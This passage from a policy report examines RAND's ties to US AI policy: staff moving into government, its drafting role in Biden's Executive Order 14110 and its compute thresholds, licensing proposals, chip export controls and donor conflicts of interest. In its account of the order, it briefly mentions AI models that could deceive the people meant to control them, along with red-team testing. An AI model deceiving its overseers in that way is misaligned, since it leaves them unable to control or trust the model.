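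His degrees are in politics and an environment-related field, and he works on partnerships between governments and AI companies, so he seems to have been there more for policy work than for testing models. A list of later jobs can miss some of the contact between RAND and these bodies, because a part-time secondee like him can bring what he learns back to RAND within a week without ever being listed as an alumnus.

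RAND's job advertisements are the only evidence that anyone from TASP went to the EU AI Office. The claim is plausible because the office needed people who understood advanced models.

One person may have moved the other way, from the American institute to RAND. A copy of their LinkedIn profile on a site run by Icebreaker Labs lists a summer internship at the institute in 2024, a RAND fellowship from November 2024 to January 2025, and then a job at OpenAI. A copied profile isn't reliable enough for this to count as a documented move.

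### The planned grant to RAND

RAND also nearly had a formal research link with the American institute. In November 2023, three days after President Biden signed his order on AI, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. The staff saw no sign of a competition or a public notice. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND was one of the two groups.

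On December 14, the three Republicans and three Democrats who lead the committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST to object (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, 2023). They criticized NIST for its lack of openness and for failing to announce a competitive process. They also doubted the quality of some AI safety research and warned that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims."

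The letter didn't name the intended recipients, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. Politico identified RAND as a recipient based on two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. A committee spokesperson confirmed that NIST had planned two grants, but would neither confirm nor deny that one was for RAND. The plan is therefore well established, and RAND was likely part of it, though that is less certain.

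RAND did not answer Politico's questions. NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made," but would not say whether it had told the committee about RAND. According to AIPressRoom, NIST also said it would reply to the lawmakers "through the appropriate channels." On December 19, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on how to test AI models. This made the institute's work more open, but it wasn't clear whether NIST did it because of the letter.

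NIST does not appear to have announced the plan's outcome or any such grant to RAND. Lawmakers were still uneasy about the institute in May 2024, when Foushee asked NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, whether it would focus too much on threats to humanity's existence and too little on present harms. Locascio replied that all its work would be "science based," according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). NIST was then spending only $6 million on the institute.

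Budget cuts may have ended the plan even if the letter didn't. NIST later told Congress that it was cutting $12.3 million from grants and similar awards in fiscal year 2024, mostly from money it had not yet awarded. A grant to RAND still under discussion would have been easy to cut. But NIST also said it was protecting priority fields, including critical and emerging technologies, so it may have spared AI research.

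If NIST had made the grant, RAND's staff could have worked with the institute without changing jobs. That might have mattered more than one or two people moving there, because a whole team would have had regular contact with the government's testers. It would also have raised the question of donors' influence on RAND more directly.

### The American center in 2026

Someone who left RAND for the American institute in late 2026 would join a small office without a permanent leader. The institute was renamed CAISI in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July.

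Fall had come from MITRE, a nonprofit that, like RAND, runs research centers for the government. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reported no reason for the resignation but cited an official's view that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Raman was still doing both jobs.

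The center had also stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that members of Congress began asking about this in August. Citing two anonymous former government officials, it also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

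Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think the center could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could be right, since a tester's warning might reach the White House quickly but never the public. The story doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding.

The center has $10 million a year, about a quarter of what NIST requested for the institute in fiscal year 2025 and an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $250,000 a year per employee, the whole budget would pay for 40 people. This limits how many people it can hire from RAND or elsewhere, and AI companies can outbid it for the best ones.

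Congress could make the center's future more secure. Representative Jay Obernolte said a planned bill would formalize it, according to the American Institute of Physics. Obernolte had signed the 2023 letter objecting to how NIST was awarding research money, so at least one of the letter's signers still wanted the government to test AI models.

For now, a recruit could still test models and brief officials, but would depend on companies' cooperation. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety agreement, and the administration hasn't explained how it will check that they do. A recruit who found a serious danger might have no way to tell other researchers. Someone who mainly wanted to publish tests of biological risk would probably do better to stay at RAND.

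## Did RAND's proposals become government policy, and did people carry them there?

RAND had its clearest influence on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. RAND staff helped draft parts of it from outside government, and several provisions resembled measures that Jeff Alstott had recommended to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. The fellowship was only about six months old when Biden signed the order, and Ashley Lin, the one fellow confirmed to have joined the White House, is known to have worked there only under President Trump.

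### Three routes from a proposal to a decision

RAND staff can send advice directly to officials, sometimes as draft text. They can also publish a study or testify to Congress, and an official they have never met may take up the idea. Or they can leave RAND for government jobs and argue for RAND's proposals there.

The best evidence of direct advice is a dated draft or email that a reader can compare with the final text. Without one, it helps if the adviser and the officials agree about what happened.

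The influence of published work is harder to show, because many groups often recommend the same thing at once. A policy that matches a RAND proposal is weak evidence of influence if the idea was popular. The evidence is strongest when the match involves something distinctive, such as an unusual number, that RAND published before anyone else proposed it.

Showing that a former RAND employee influenced a decision from inside government requires evidence that the person worked on that decision, argued for the proposal and made some difference to the outcome. A job title is not enough. Officials occasionally describe such work themselves. Dean Ball, a former official in the White House science office, told Lawfare that the job would "heavily involve leading the drafting of the action plan," meaning President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. Ball's job had nothing to do with RAND's fellowship, but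 a similar statement from a former fellow would be good evidence.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The provisions closest to RAND's work are in Section 4, on safety and security. The order also covered immigration, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, so even a large role in Section 4 would not mean that RAND wrote the whole order.

Section 4 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. These were large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by deceiving the people meant to control them.

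A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous abilities or make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

Commerce was supposed to decide exactly which models and clusters the rules covered. Until it did, the order set temporary thresholds:

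| What the rule covered | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most AI models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections inside one data center |

### How the 10^26 threshold worked

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. The usual way to estimate the number needed to train a language model is:

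operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25, which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^26, and its developer would have to report it, even though the extra text might make very little difference to what the model could do.

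The threshold was still practical, because a company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training, while nobody can be sure in advance whether a model will be able to help someone make a weapon. But training methods improve, so a later model might be more dangerous than an earlier one despite using fewer operations. The order required Commerce to update its technical definitions regularly, which could have partly addressed this problem.

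The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the training run would probably take several weeks. The government would learn about both the run and the machines capable of it.

Alstott (2023) had proposed the same figure of 10^26 in Senate testimony titled *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, and described it as several times higher than the figure for any previous AI system. The threshold was therefore aimed mostly at models that companies had not yet built.

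### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists three witnesses at the hearing on September 19, 2023: Alstott; Gregory Allen, who directed an AI center; and Dewey Murdick, who led CSET. Alstott made six recommendations, and a year later Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" (the letter is on the Senate Commerce Committee website).

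| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Required reports on large clusters and told Commerce to propose checks on foreign cloud customers | Strong on reporting, partial on customers, none on securing clusters |
| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Made developers above the same threshold report how they protected their models | Partial |
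| Have independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results and told NIST to write testing guidelines | Weak |
| Create a "safe harbor" where companies and government could share safety problems | Section 4 has no safe harbor | None in Section 4 |
| Make gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines check their customers | Encouraged customer checks and tied federal research money to them | Partial |
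| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening of sequences, without setting a length | Partial |

Cruz overstated the match. The order addresses the subjects of five of the recommendations, but often with much weaker measures. Section 4, which Cruz linked most closely to RAND, contains nothing like a safe harbor, which would let companies disclose problems without fear of punishment. It instead requires them to report test results to the government, which could make them more cautious about what they write down.

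The largest gap concerns independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the agency can stop a launch. The order required companies to tell the government what their tests had found, but gave the government no power to stop a model's release. It also directed the Energy Department to develop its own tools for evaluating AI, which would have given the government some ability to check companies' results.

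Alstott wanted developers to secure their models, but the order only required them to describe their security measures. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. The government would at least know about the problem and might then persuade the company to fix it.

The customer checks were also narrower than proposed. Alstott wanted "know-your-customer" rules, like those banks use to verify who holds an account, for anyone running a computation large enough to train a powerful model. The order required reports only on foreign customers, because Biden based this part on emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks.

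The order also set a higher threshold for clusters. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform roughly 1 to 4 × 10^15 operations per second at most, depending on the number format. Reaching the order's threshold would take 25,000 to 100,000 of these chips, compared with 10,000 in Alstott's example.

The two recommendations on gene synthesis fared better. Gene synthesis companies make custom DNA, and Alstott warned that falling costs were giving more people the means to create diseases. The order directed the White House science office to design a framework for screening both customers and the sequences they requested. Agencies funding life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy from companies that followed it. This gave companies a strong commercial reason to screen, though buyers without federal money could still use companies that didn't follow the framework.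 The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the screening, which Alstott had not specifically asked for.

Biden's measures may have been weaker because he lacked the authority to impose stronger ones, not because the White House disagreed with Alstott. An executive order cannot create new legal duties for companies without a statute behind it. The president already had some authority to collect information and attach conditions to research money, but a full system of independent assessment would probably have needed an act of Congress.

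### RAND's part in the drafting

According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They were particularly involved in Section 4. The scientist is presumably Alstott, who held that title. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

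RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz's summary, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday defended its involvement as normal work for RAND, which does research and shares it with policymakers.

DailyAI also wrote that RAND's help included "drafting the final documents," which is probably too strong. The site was summarizing Politico, and even Cruz, who had a strong incentive to emphasize RAND's role, claimed only that it had supplied substantial drafts. White House officials could have rewritten these heavily before Biden signed anything.

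RAND's account and Politico's can both be true. A page of draft text can be an initial recommendation, and officials may use all of it or almost none. Settling how much of the final order RAND wrote would require comparing it with RAND's drafts. Politico's report and RAND's partial confirmation are still good evidence that RAND advised the White House directly.

The testimony itself probably influenced the order less than the close match suggests. Alstott spoke only 41 days before Biden signed the order, and officials had very likely been drafting it for some time, since it assigned work to much of the federal government. Alstott was probably telling the Senate what he or his colleagues were also telling the White House, so the similarities are better evidence of their private advice than of the testimony's effect.

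RAND's other center in this field, the Meselson Center, seems to have had little direct involvement in the order. Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor the center had worked on it or known about it beforehand, though he thought the center's work might have indirectly influenced parts that did not concern security. He did not say which parts, but the gene synthesis rules are a reasonable guess because the center had worked on DNA synthesis screening. His denial does not cover Alstott's team at TASP.

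Staff movement did matter in one respect, since the contacts Alstott and Matheny took to RAND probably helped them advise on the order from outside government. Both had worked at the science office and the National Security Council. The order made the science office responsible for the gene synthesis framework and gave the national security adviser a leading role in a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

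### Proposals that already had sponsors

Others had promoted several of the ideas in the order before RAND did. Nevo told VentureBeat that the provisions on model weights were already in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House, months before RAND published its report on protecting weights. RAND did not have to persuade the White House that stolen weights were a problem, though its advice may have affected the details.

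The checks on cloud customers date back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Biden's order added reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models and checks by companies that resold cloud services abroad. RAND could have suggested those additions, but the basic policy came from Trump's order.

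The government had also worked on gene synthesis before the order, which required the science office to incorporate existing federal guidance into the new framework. Biosecurity specialists had worried about mail-order DNA for years. Alstott's contribution would most likely have been to connect the problem to AI, which could help a person with little training use the DNA they bought.

RAND itself is more likely to have influenced the rules on clusters and the figure of 10^26. Alstott publicly stated the exact figure in the order before the order came out. But 10^26 is a round number, and others who wanted a threshold just above existing models could easily have chosen it. Alstott might also have taken it from a draft already circulating in the White House. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to know who proposed it.

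Biden would probably have issued an order on AI safety without RAND. RAND's help more likely changed the technical details, such as which clusters counted as large. These details can matter a great deal, because a threshold ten times higher could have exempted every company for another year or two.

### What survived the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Three days later he ordered senior officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The reporting rules and the gene synthesis framework no longer had presidential instructions behind them, though agencies can sometimes continue work under other authority.

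In an April 2024 RAND paper, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Cruz quoted the passage in his letter as a cause for concern. The main weakness of RAND's success in 2023 was that when a president adopts a proposal without Congress, the next president can drop it just as quickly.

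Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new order concentrates on cyberattacks and makes companies' cooperation voluntary. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

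Under the new order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by using a classified test of their hacking abilities instead of a threshold based on computing power. This avoids the problem that a small increase in training text could push a harmless model over the threshold. But a company may not know whether its model is covered until the government tests it, and outsiders cannot examine the test.

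Three of Alstott's recommendations have rough equivalents in Trump's policies of June 2026. Early access for the government, which companies can refuse, resembles part of the independent assessment Alstott recommended. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. They would mostly share information about flaws in ordinary software, whereas Alstott wanted companies to share safety problems in their AI systems. A separate memorandum, signed on June 5, directs national security agencies to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI.

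None of this is evidence that RAND influenced Trump's orders. By 2026 AI could find serious software flaws, which gave officials an obvious reason to want early access to new models. The Congressional Research Service also describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward protecting systems from outside threats. RAND had long worked on that kind of protection, but so had the government's own security agencies.

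The voluntary approach has already had at least one exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It did so without the review system that Alstott had proposed.

### The licensing proposal that failed

Alstott's most ambitious proposal did not become policy. It would have required companies to get a government license to work on the most advanced AI systems, in order to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. On April 19, 2023, he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. According to Bordelon, he attached a detailed plan for the licensing and said he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties."

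Alstott told the recipients that the document was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he had wanted privacy because the plan was not final. That explanation is reasonable, since people often circulate drafts for comment. But the public knows about this attempt to influence Congress only because a reporter learned of the email. RAND staff have probably given much other private advice, successful or not, that never became public.

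Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included it in a proposed law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security urged Congress to adopt it. Because licensing had so many influential supporters, a licensing law would have been hard to credit to RAND even if it had passed.

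Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would strengthen existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies, not smaller ones. AI companies were split over licensing. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners," though Matheny later joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

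Biden's order set reporting rules but did not require licenses. Trump's 2026 order states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

Congress was still considering the question that September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills and proposals already introduced in the two chambers. More than three years after Alstott's email, there was still no federal licensing law. A power to block releases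 would come close to what he wanted, but by then senators had many other reasons to propose it.

Alstott had contacts in both parties, and his testimony made an impression. Senator Mitt Romney said it and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." But legislation needed a majority, and Congress was hearing from many other people too. In 2023, the White House could act on RAND's advice without a vote, which probably explains much of why RAND succeeded then and failed in Congress.

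### Testing staff movement on chip exports

Chip export controls allow a comparison between what a former fellow publicly recommended and what the government later did. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released powerful AI models, reportedly built for a fraction of the cost of American ones. Some people concluded that US limits on chip sales to China had backfired and should end. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim disagreed, and RAND summarized their position in *DeepSeek's Success Reveals the Need for Smarter U.S. Export Controls* (2025).

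Lin and Heim argued that the controls should become more targeted and adapt faster to changes in AI. They also wanted the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to get better at finding and preventing violations. They warned that an unrestricted flow of advanced chips could waste America's advantage in computing power.

Lin later joined the White House science office. In January 2026 the administration eased restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Eleven months later officials were still allowing these sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The change loosened controls but fell well short of the unrestricted flow that Lin and Heim had warned about.

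This is not evidence of what Lin advised. Lin may not have started the job by January, and may never have worked on export controls there. If Lin did work on them, officials may have heard the case for tighter controls and rejected it. Lin's views could also have changed, or Lin might have thought limited H200 sales were acceptable. Junior officials don't decide such matters, and their advice to superiors usually stays private.

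The decision does count against the much stronger claim that putting people from RAND in the White House is enough to enact the policies they wrote about. A president who wants a trade deal, or who accepts Nvidia's argument that sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips, can overrule the staff. The Washington Examiner reported that the administration also rescinded a Biden rule restricting chip exports, even though Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

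Policy began to tighten again in November 2026, after spying allegations involving Nvidia. The Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Reuters (2026) reported in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* that three chip measures were also under consideration for the annual defense bill.

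The administration did not want to go much further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the defense package. One would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200. Congress had not yet passed the package.

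Lin and Heim wanted controls that responded faster and were harder to evade. The government then closed a loophole, in line with this, but the timing suggests that the Nvidia allegations were the immediate cause. RAND's work may have helped officials decide what to do once they wanted to act, as think-tank research often does, but showing that would take evidence from the people who wrote the rule.

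### Looking for a former fellow behind a decision

Ben Buchanan is the best-documented case of a think-tank researcher shaping AI policy from inside the White House. Matheny brought him in from CSET on an IPA assignment. The news site Semafor, quoted in the Washington Examiner, called him "one of the key architects" of Biden's effort to restrict chip exports. Showing that a former RAND fellow shaped policy would require similar evidence of the fellow's job and their part in a particular decision.

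No public record shows anything this specific about Lin. Cruz's letter is the most detailed attack on RAND's role in Biden's order, but it names no former RAND fellow working in the government. Cruz asked Matheny to identify people who had moved from government to RAND since the order, but not people who had moved from RAND to government. Evidence about another fellow may exist, particularly at the National Security Council, where much of the staff's work is classified.

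The closest possible example is Bilva Chandra, who very probably moved from RAND to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The order gave Commerce 240 days, until late June 2024, to report on ways to label AI-generated content and verify where images and video came from. Chandra wrote about this subject for RAND in March and April 2024 and led work on it at the institute, so a RAND author may have helped carry out a task in the order.

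But Biden had assigned that task before RAND published either paper, so any influence would have been on how officials did it. It also isn't clear that Chandra was ever a fellow. Comparing Chandra's RAND papers with Commerce's successive drafts on labeling AI content would show whether any of RAND's specific proposals reached the final version.

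## Did the funding and the moves create a conflict of interest?

No public record shows that anyone who moved from RAND into government broke a conflict-of-interest law. To break one, an official would have to do government work that affected their own finances or their outside employer's.

The record shows an appearance of conflict, meaning facts that would make a reasonable person doubt someone's impartiality. Jason Matheny helped oversee the AI company Anthropic while RAND was helping the White House write rules for such companies. There is even stronger evidence of unequal access, because donors paid for people who could reach officials far more easily than most of their critics could.

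### The donors' ties to AI companies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon in 2023 that congressional fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He was talking about Horizon's fellows, and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress." In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz made a similar charge against RAND, writing that it had "personal and financial connections" to Anthropic and OpenAI.

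Bordelon had reported most of these ties, and Cruz added the last one in the table.

| Tie | Who could profit from it |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 | Moskovitz, if Anthropic's value rose |
| Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in 2023 | Nobody, according to Open Philanthropy, which said he had no financial interest |
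| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president | Probably his household, through any shares she held |
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Nobody at Open Philanthropy, since it was a grant and bought no shares |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company in 2016 | Altman and the other investors, if the software company did well |
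| Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND researcher, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023 | Nobody, as far as is known |

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. Citing McCauley as evidence of OpenAI's influence is also odd, because she left its board in the upheaval after the directors fired Altman and later warned publicly against letting AI companies govern themselves.

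Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is the most serious of these ties. He told Bordelon that he would put any returns back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or the people they supported. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. That largely removed his personal financial interest in the company, but if the charity kept the shares, the amount it can give away depends partly on how well Anthropic does.

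A financial motive also requires policies that would make Anthropic more valuable, and RAND's proposals wouldn't clearly do that. Licensing might have protected established companies from new competitors, as Deborah Raji argued, but an Anthropic cofounder opposed it. Jeff Alstott also wanted outside assessors who could hold back an unsafe model, which could have cost Anthropic a great deal. Limits on chip sales to China fit a financial motive better, because they slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals and the company lobbied to keep them. But the best-known think-tank researcher behind those limits came from Georgetown.

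Matheny and Alstott weren't government officials when RAND advised on Biden's order, so the conflict-of-interest law for officials did not apply to that advice. The law would apply to a fellow who took a federal job, but it does not cover the investments of the donor who funded the fellowship. Nothing suggests that Ashley Lin, the one fellow confirmed to have joined the White House, had a financial interest in her work there.

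### Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial stake in the company some control over it. The trustees could choose some of the company's directors, and were due to choose a majority within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from September 2023, named Matheny as one of the first five trustees. Anthropic's board had chosen all five after a year-long search.

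A year later Cruz wrote to Matheny, "you are one of five members" of the trust. Matheny had already left in December 2023, nine months before the letter, and Cruz cited only the original announcement. Anthropic said Matheny left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a statement quoted in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). VentureBeat had reported that his term would end on December 31, so he may simply have chosen not to serve another.

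Matheny was a trustee in the weeks before Biden signed the order, the period that matters most, so Cruz's mistake doesn't help him much. Anthropic announced the trust on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott presented his six recommendations to the Senate, and Biden signed the order on October 30. For at least those six weeks, Matheny, RAND's president, had a role in overseeing a company that the order would cover. RAND staff were supplying draft text for the order at around the same time.

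RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said in October 2023 that the position had been reviewed for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee." That addresses personal profit but not loyalty, since the trust exists to serve Anthropic's mission and a trustee may want the company to succeed without owning any of it. But Matheny's role was to hold Anthropic to its public purpose, not to lobby for it, and no evidence shows that he changed RAND's advice to suit the company.

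If he had still worked at the White House, he would probably have had to stay out of decisions that directly affected Anthropic, because the federal conflict-of-interest law also covers organizations an official serves as a trustee. Because he headed a think tank instead, he and RAND could decide what was acceptable. Anthropic says that by December he had concluded that the two roles might conflict.

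### Whether the money narrowed the debate

A donor who isn't seeking profit can still influence policy by paying many people to study the same problem. Raji, the Berkeley AI researcher, feared that lawmakers would concentrate on human extinction and neglect harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He worried that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest.

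Hiday answered that researchers "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. RAND is large enough to do both easily, but Venkatasubramanian's point was that a congressional committee with time for one AI bill may not be able to.

Bordelon described another effect in a Politico interview, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). He said Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its money beyond the area to study, but gave so much that policy experts who doubted the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so on the record. A Washington researcher on AI and biosecurity told Politico much the same in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, and asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. The researcher said Washington had "skipped entirely over" the work of finding out whether a risk exists at all. We can't tell from a few such accounts how common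 the fear was, though people who are afraid of losing their funding are unlikely to give their names.

In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" to apply to what became Horizon's fellowship. It also said there that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both told Bordelon that they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Even without screening, an invitation like that would affect who applied.

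The effect on policy is harder to see. Biden's order, RAND's greatest success, also covered privacy and workers' rights, so concern about catastrophe did not exclude those subjects. RAND's own AI researchers wrote about faked images and the power grid as well.

The critics' argument that the danger was speculative has also become weaker. By 2026 President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order and had no sympathy for effective altruism, was having the National Security Agency test models for hacking ability. He was treating AI security, which RAND's fellows had studied with donors' money, as a practical problem. This doesn't settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

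### RAND's reputation for objectivity

At an all-staff meeting in October 2023, a RAND employee said that the organization's links to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism were damaging its reputation for objectivity. Politico obtained a recording of the meeting. Schreckinger reported that some employees feared RAND was being used to put the movement's ideas into policy, but did not say how many.

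Hiday said that RAND's "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Sella Nevo, then head of RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that Politico's reporting had a "conspiratorial tone." He said that giving research to policymakers "is literally what we do" and that RAND had done it for decades.

An AI researcher interviewed by Politico, and quoted by Liberty Nation, accepted that a think tank may help an administration carry out its own priorities. But the researcher said RAND had gone from "technical assistance" to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself.

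The researcher identified a real change in how RAND worked, though "influence operation" is too strong a term, since think tanks of every kind suggest policies to governments. Discretionary gifts let RAND choose a question itself and then take the answer to an agency. RAND has always advised officials, as Nevo said, but it had less freedom to choose the subject when the officials were paying.

Any damage to RAND's reputation has not visibly hurt its finances. Federal agencies still provided most of its revenue in fiscal year 2025, and contributions to RAND roughly tripled that year. But Senator Ted Cruz openly attacked RAND, and in a bipartisan letter in December 2023, the House Science Committee had already cited a RAND report as an example of weak AI safety research.

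### Disclosure and the Cruz inquiries

The connections were easy to miss, even for a journalist who covered AI. In December 2023, a VentureBeat reporter interviewed Nevo and a coauthor about their RAND study of how to protect AI models from theft. The article left out that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the study and that the study's writers had ties to effective altruism. Nobody had hidden this information, but the reporter had not thought to look for it. The reporter learned of the wider network from Politico the next day and published a second article about it.

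David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Horizon made the problem worse by standing between the donor and the fellows. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he told Bordelon. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

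Cruz took up the issue in July 2024 with letters to four federal agencies, including the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He asked about staff whom agencies had hired or borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to carry out Biden's order, and set a July 15 deadline.

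The White House had announced in April that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under the order but had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz concluded from this that agencies must have borrowed outside staff. That doesn't follow, because existing employees could have done much of the work, and many of the tasks were reports and guidelines.

Cruz had a better case on transparency. Agencies didn't have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, and in one of the letters, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he argued that they could obtain staff this way while "avoiding oversight." Axios' *Scoop* mentioned his inquiry alongside earlier concerns about Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose money had helped pay people in government science offices. Cruz also cited a report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council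 and the Defense and Commerce Departments, though these were presumably Horizon's fellows, not RAND's.

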